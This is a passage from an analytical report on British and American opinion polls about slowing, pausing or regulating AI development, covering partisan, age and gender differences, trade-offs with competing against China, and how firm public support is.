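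Diffusion's figures on concern do not show that Britons are more worried than Americans. Diffusion found that 69% of Britons were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited. In Pew's June 2026 survey, only 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited, but Pew also offered a middle option. Among people who leaned one way or the other, 78% of Britons were concerned (69 ÷ 88), compared with 85% of Americans (52 ÷ 61).

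### What people would give up for safety

British support for caution varies with the trade-off the pollster mentions. Diffusion cites a poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, in which 89% said safety should come before speed even if development slowed. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), 66% wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development and innovation. Some of the 23-point gap is probably due to wording, because hardly anyone opposes "safety" as a goal, while "close regulation" is one way to pursue it.

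Support was lower still when Public First brought in international competition. In 2024 it asked people to choose between two policies for the UK:

- Staying at the technological frontier, by developing AI rapidly so that the country has the world's most powerful systems.
- Developing AI responsibly, even at the cost of slower progress and of China or another country moving ahead.

The public was almost evenly divided: 39% chose the frontier, 43% chose responsible development and 18% were unsure. Excluding those who were unsure, 52% chose responsible development. The wording made both options attractive, but it also stated the downside of caution unusually explicitly. Americans gave a much more cautious answer in September 2026, when 73% told Reuters and Ipsos that safe development mattered more than keeping a lead over other countries. That question did not name China, and Britain has less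 of a lead to lose, so the difference does not show that Britons are more competitive.

The Public First result weakens any claim that the British public would accept a slowdown whatever the consequences. ControlAI's polls found large majorities for restrictions, but the published summaries do not mention asking people to weigh those restrictions against falling behind another country. A treaty might avoid that trade-off, and 78% supported a global watchdog for AI in ControlAI's 2023 poll.

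### The general mood

Two surveys by NatCen, a British social research organisation, and others show that support for regulating AI rose after ChatGPT's release. *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* covers the later survey, which NatCen carried out for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute between 25 October and 24 November 2024. The 3,513 respondents came from a probability panel, which NatCen recruits from random-sample studies such as the British Social Attitudes survey, so the results are a useful check on the opt-in polls.

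In that survey, 72% wanted laws and regulation for AI, up from 62% in the earlier survey. If the two surveys were about equally precise, the margin of error for the change is about three points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the ten-point rise. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) dates the 62% to 2022, before ChatGPT's release, but NatCen labels the earlier survey 2022/23, so some interviews may have taken place shortly after the release.

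The question is also milder than the 72% headline figure suggests. Say describes that figure as the share who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Someone could give that answer because they want to use AI more, rather than because they want companies to build it more slowly.

Concern rose for five of the six uses of AI that both surveys covered, all but driverless cars. It rose most for AI that assesses whether people qualify for welfare benefits, from 44% to 59%. Few respondents would have associated this use with frontier AI, and only 18% had heard of this use before the 2024 survey. The rise therefore suggests a broader loss of confidence in automated systems.

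Diffusion treats the increase from 62% to 72% as part of a longer trend, with its own result of 85% as the latest point. But the 85% is the share who said the UK needs stronger laws to make AI safe, rather than voluntary industry guidelines. Diffusion argues that the trend cannot be an artefact of the question because different methods and wordings "all" point the same way. Agreement among different polls is good evidence that most people want regulation, but it is not evidence that the majority grew by 13 points after 2024, because a change of question alone could produce such a rise.

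The government's tracker covers the period around ChatGPT's release more closely. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a government advisory body, reported that the survey firm Savanta interviewed 4,320 adults for it in June and July 2022 and 4,225 in August 2023. In the second survey, 95% had heard of AI, a significant increase that *The tide is changing* (2023) links to the arrival of large language models.

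The August 2023 survey also found widespread recognition of existential risks from AI. *Public attitudes to data and AI* suggests this probably reflected the attention to such risks in the preceding months. But when respondents chose between possible uses of AI, the use itself generally influenced them more than the risks or benefits attached to it. People can be very positive about AI that detects cancer and alarmed about superintelligence, so a general measure of attitudes to AI may miss changes in either view.

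Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023) found that in November 2023, 39% saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity for British society, 19% saw it as more of an opportunity and 35% saw it as equally both. On national security, 52% saw more risk and 13% more opportunity. Views on the economy were less negative, with 32% seeing more risk and 23% more opportunity.

The clearest recent change is in the answers to questions that Ipsos repeats in its Global Trends survey. Ipsos (2026) published the latest British figures on 11 September 2026, the day before Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to slow down, so his appeal cannot have affected the results.

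| Statement | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is having a positive impact on the world: agree | 42% | 35% | −7 |
| AI is having a positive impact on the world: disagree | 41% | 49% | +8 |
| Fear that technological progress is destroying our lives: agree | 55% | 62% | +7 |

If Ipsos questioned about 1,000 people each year, all three changes exceed the margin of error of about six points. In 2025 the public was evenly split on whether AI was having a positive impact, and a year later those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 14 percentage points. King's College London found a similar balance in April 2026, when 24% agreed that AI was positive for humanity and 39% disagreed.

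The share of people who fear that technological progress is destroying people's lives was at its highest since Ipsos first asked in 1997. According to Ipsos, it has doubled since 2013. That implies a 2013 figure of about 31%, so roughly three-quarters of the rise had happened by 2025. Social media, smartphones and other technologies could have contributed as much to the rise as AI.

Other polls from autumn 2026 are consistent with these findings. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings about the technology. Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026) reports that three in five Britons were not fans of the big AI companies. Yet YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half the public used AI every week.

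In the United States, people who see more risk in AI are much more likely to support slowing it or banning its advanced forms. If the same is true in Britain, the worsening mood since 2025 should have raised support for a ban above the 60% that ControlAI found that January. The increase could be only a few points, though, and ControlAI does not appear to have published a later round that would test this.

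Two institute directors at King's College London interpreted their survey differently. Elena Simperl, of the AI institute, said the British public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but wants companies to do it better. Bobby Duffy, of the Policy Institute, said "the public's instinct is move more carefully" and pointed to majorities for regulation and for protecting jobs over fast adoption. The finding that 66% accepted slower development in return for close regulation fits both interpretations, because the question did not ask whether a slowdown was desirable in itself.

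That survey was the first wave of a planned tracker. If King's College London repeats the question in the same words, Britain will have its first measure of how willingness to accept slower AI development changes over time. With another sample of 2,000, support would have to rise or fall from 66% by about four points to exceed sampling noise.

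## Who supports slowing AI, and how firm is that support?

More than half of both Democrats and Republicans think AI is developing too fast, but the share is now much higher among Democrats. Women and older people have generally been the most cautious, although young adults have recently grown more pessimistic. Most Americans favour caution when a pollster asks them to choose, but few worried much about AI in their daily lives in 2023, and hardly any called it the most important issue for Congress in 2026.

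### Is a party gap opening?

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found no difference between the parties in support for a pause. In September 2026, according to Labow, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. A gap seems to have opened, but the two polls used different questions, and the size of the gap varies across other recent polls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* shows a slightly larger gap than Labow's in early 2026, while the parties were at most six points apart on the AI Policy Institute's main safety items that June. In the table, a plus sign means a higher share among Democrats.

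| Poll | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | +24 |
| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI | 61% | 52% | +9 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% | +5 |
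| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | 84% | 83% | +1 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A formal review before release | 64% | 66% | −2 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Government testing for national security risks | 56% | 65% | −9 |

AP-NORC (2026) reports a margin of error of 4.3 points for its 1,066 Democrats and 4.7 for its 669 Republicans, compared with 2.9 for all adults. The party margins are larger because each party is only part of the sample. Combined, they give a margin of 6.4 points for the gap between the parties, so the true gap was probably between 16 and 28 points.

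The AI Policy Institute's poll had about half as many Republicans as the other poll. For results near 80%, the margin of error for its party gaps is about eight points, so its five-point gap on mandatory standards could be anywhere from 13 points to three points in the other direction. Even 13 points is well short of the other poll's 22-point gap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two polls.

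Most of the difference probably comes from the questions. Respondents who say that AI is moving too fast, or that the government has done too little, are judging how things are going under a Republican president, and some Republicans may not want to criticise him. The AI Policy Institute asked about safeguards, such as an off switch, without mentioning who was in charge. When it gave national security as the purpose, Republicans were more supportive than Democrats.

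President Trump's September 2026 dismissal of a slowdown cannot be the only cause of the partisan gap, because the Annenberg survey found a similar gap six months earlier. In April 2023, under a Democratic president, Rethink Priorities had already found Democrats more favourable than Republicans to having a federal agency regulate AI, even though the parties agreed about a pause. This difference suggests that respondents may have imagined companies pausing voluntarily.

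The Annenberg Public Policy Center calls AI regulation "less polarized", but only compared with other issues. It asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have, a gap of 65 points. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were about ten points wider.

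Republicans may have become less worried about the pace of AI during 2026. The share who thought it was too fast was 12 points lower in AP-NORC's September poll than in YouGov's late May poll. If YouGov surveyed about 500 Republicans, the margin of error for that difference is between seven and eight points, but the polls used different wording and panels, which could explain some or all of the gap.

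Neither party has yet won the public's trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) covers a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans led by 42% to 40%, within the margin of error. Many people reject both parties when pollsters offer that option. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% agreed with neither party's AI policies, the highest figure for any of the 12 issues Pew asked about. The figure for the budget deficit was 33%. Many voters therefore have no party position to follow, and the gap could widen if the parties take clearer sides.

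### Age and gender

In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, the oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause, and men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose it. Supporters outnumbered opponents in every group the researchers examined.

Support for a pause was strongest among women and older people, although both groups were more doubtful than men and younger people that AI would ever become more intelligent than humans. Older people were also less likely than younger people to think that AI might cause human extinction. Across the whole sample, people who expected extinction were more likely to support a pause, and so were people who expected more harm than good. Women and older people presumably had other reasons for caution. Women, for example, were more pessimistic than men about AI's overall effects.

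In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked about the statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Adults aged 18 to 24 were the age group most likely to disagree, though a majority of them still supported it.

Three years later, the AI Policy Institute also found more concern among women and older voters. It reports that 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about AI. Concern rose from 41% among voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% among those aged 65 and over, a gap far too large for chance to explain. Younger voters were also less likely to want compulsory government review of the most capable models (50%, compared with 65% of all voters).

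In Gallup's surveys, however, adults under 30 were ten points less likely than the public as a whole to think AI did more harm than good in 2023, but eight points more likely in 2026. Young people may be more excited than older people by what AI can do and still expect it to do more harm than good, which would reconcile Gallup's result with the AI Policy Institute's. Neither series shows whether young adults have also become more supportive of slowing AI.

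### Left and right in Britain

British surveys have not broken down support for a pause in the same way, but there is good evidence on regulation. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, used NatCen's survey from late 2024 and found that 76% of the most left-wing third of respondents and 70% of the most right-wing third said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. On a separate scale from libertarian to authoritarian views, the figures were 77% for the most libertarian third and 67% for the most authoritarian third.

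Most of these differences remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, ethnicity, income and digital skills. But income and digital skills predicted support for regulation better than political views did.

Politics mattered more for some uses of AI. The right-wing group thought the benefits of using AI to assess welfare claims outweighed their concerns, while the left-wing group thought the opposite. The left was also more worried about job losses from large language models (48%, compared with 37% on the right). These groups are based on people's values, not the party they support, so the six-point difference over laws is not directly comparable with the American party gaps.

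### How strongly do people feel?

In YouGov's first poll of April 2023, 41% of respondents strongly supported a pause, making up 59% of all supporters. In Verasight's 2025 poll, 36% strongly supported one, making up 54% of supporters. The two polls described different pauses, so this is only weak evidence that enthusiasm has declined.

Survey respondents can easily choose "strongly," so how much they worry about AI is a stricter test of how firm their support is. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, 51% supported a pause and 72% worried little or not at all about AI, so at least 23% did both (51 + 72 − 100). Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war.

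Worry barely changed between Rethink Priorities' April and June 2023 polls, even though the heads of the leading AI companies signed a public warning about extinction in that time. In June, 68% worried at most a little. A randomly chosen person from the June sample had a 52% chance of being more worried than one from April, where 50% would mean no change.

People express much more concern when a question names the danger. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. The contrast with 2023 may partly reflect three more years of news, but people can also sincerely call a danger concerning even if they rarely think about it.

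### Does AI decide votes?

AI ranks low when people must pick a single issue. In May 2026, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) found that 1% of likely voters in competitive districts chose AI as the top priority for Congress. Two months later, Pew asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. The economy led with 29%. Daniller and colleagues list every answer that at least 4% gave, and AI is not among them.

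Similarly, just 6% of senior congressional staffers in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living.

More people choose AI when they can pick several issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 69% for health care. September's warnings from the AI companies may have made AI more important to voters, but the change in question format could explain the whole difference between 1% and 35%.

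The top priorities in Gallup's October survey were similar: the economy, health care and the war in Iran (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). EconoTimes reports that 30% of registered voters in that survey rated data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran.

Opinion on AI may first affect elections through data centres. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, found that 61% of voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centres locally, while 8% liked such officials. The share who disliked them was higher among Democratic voters (75%) than among Republican voters (44%). But voters may oppose a local data centre for reasons unrelated to how fast companies should develop AI.

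### Safety or staying ahead of China

In American politics, the main argument against slowing AI is that China would take the lead. The AI Policy Institute tested this argument in a June 2024 survey of 1,040 Americans (margin of error 3.4 points). TIME reports that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

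The wording made caution easy to choose. It described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, which gave respondents who cared most about national security a reason to choose it too. The question omitted the possibility that caution would let China win.

On a more demanding question in the same survey, half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system. Only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage, and 27% took neither side. The cautious option assumed that the United States could impose restrictions on every other country, which many opponents of a slowdown doubt.

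Reuters and Ipsos asked about the trade-off more plainly in September 2026, and 73% put safety first while 23% put keeping a lead over other countries first. But keeping a lead is less urgent than avoiding defeat, and the question did not warn respondents that a rival might overtake their country. Britons were almost evenly split when Public First gave them that warning in a 2024 poll.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. At least a quarter of adults must therefore value both goals highly. The poll didn't make people choose between the goals, so it doesn't show which one these adults would give up if they had to.

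People seem more willing to accept slower AI development when no rival is involved. EconoTimes reports that in Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI even if they slowed development.

### What happened when people saw the arguments

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about threats to humanity's survival, tested whether news coverage could change opinions on a pause. It recruited 300 Americans through Prolific, in groups of 50, and asked whether AI laboratories should stop training systems more capable than GPT-4 for at least six months. Each group then saw a news item about the dangers of AI and answered again.

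| Answer, averaged across groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories should pause: yes | 24% | 39% |
| Laboratories should pause: yes or maybe | 61% | 73% |
| Government should impose a pause if laboratories do not: yes | 22% | 35% |
| Government should impose a pause if laboratories do not: yes or maybe | 56% | 69% |

The 15-point rise in support for a voluntary pause is too large to be sampling noise, but it may overstate how far the news changed people's minds. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing a news item. Participants could easily guess what the researchers were testing, and some may have given the answer they thought was expected. They also answered straight after seeing the item, so the effect may have faded within days.

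The experiment cannot show which items worked best, because a group of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 points. Support reached 54% after items from CNN and CNBC, and fell after one from Fox News. The participants were also not typical Americans. One reader of the study pointed out that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

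Before respondents saw the news items, only 24% said yes to a pause and another 37% said "maybe". Rethink Priorities, also recruiting through Prolific, found 51% in favour that same month. The samples and questions differed in other ways, but many people who say they support a pause may be leaning towards it without having made up their minds.

Opposing arguments made almost no difference in YouGov's randomised test that month. Naming the people on each side may matter more, as the 14-point drop in support for California's AI safety bill suggests.

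### Broad but shallow?

Sceptics can make a strong case from these findings. Most people favour caution, but they seldom think about AI, rank it below many other issues and often choose a milder policy when offered one. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions" and that more extreme positions might have little mass appeal. Daniel Colson, the AI Policy Institute's director, told TIME in 2024 that voters did not see stopping AI development as an option and wanted a "third way" between that and giving the industry free rein.

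People can still sincerely hold an opinion on an issue they consider a low priority. Few people worry about the safety of medicines each day or vote on it, but most would object if a government stopped testing medicines. Support for slowing AI also didn't collapse when pollsters added the critics' arguments, which suggests that it doesn't consist mainly of pseudo-opinions.

The sceptics have a stronger case about particular policies. Answers to a question about a six-month pause, a ban or a safety review depend heavily on which alternatives the question offers, and a politician who backed any one of these policies could not count on the majority in the polls. Support for caution in general is firmer, and it holds among men and women, in every age group and in both parties.

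Party loyalty may be the greatest threat to support for slowing AI. In an AP-NORC poll that began eleven days after Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Given the margin of error, the true figure could be just under half, and without an earlier AP-NORC result, it is impossible to tell how many Republicans had changed their minds. But Trump's opposition had not persuaded most Republicans that the pace was right or too slow.
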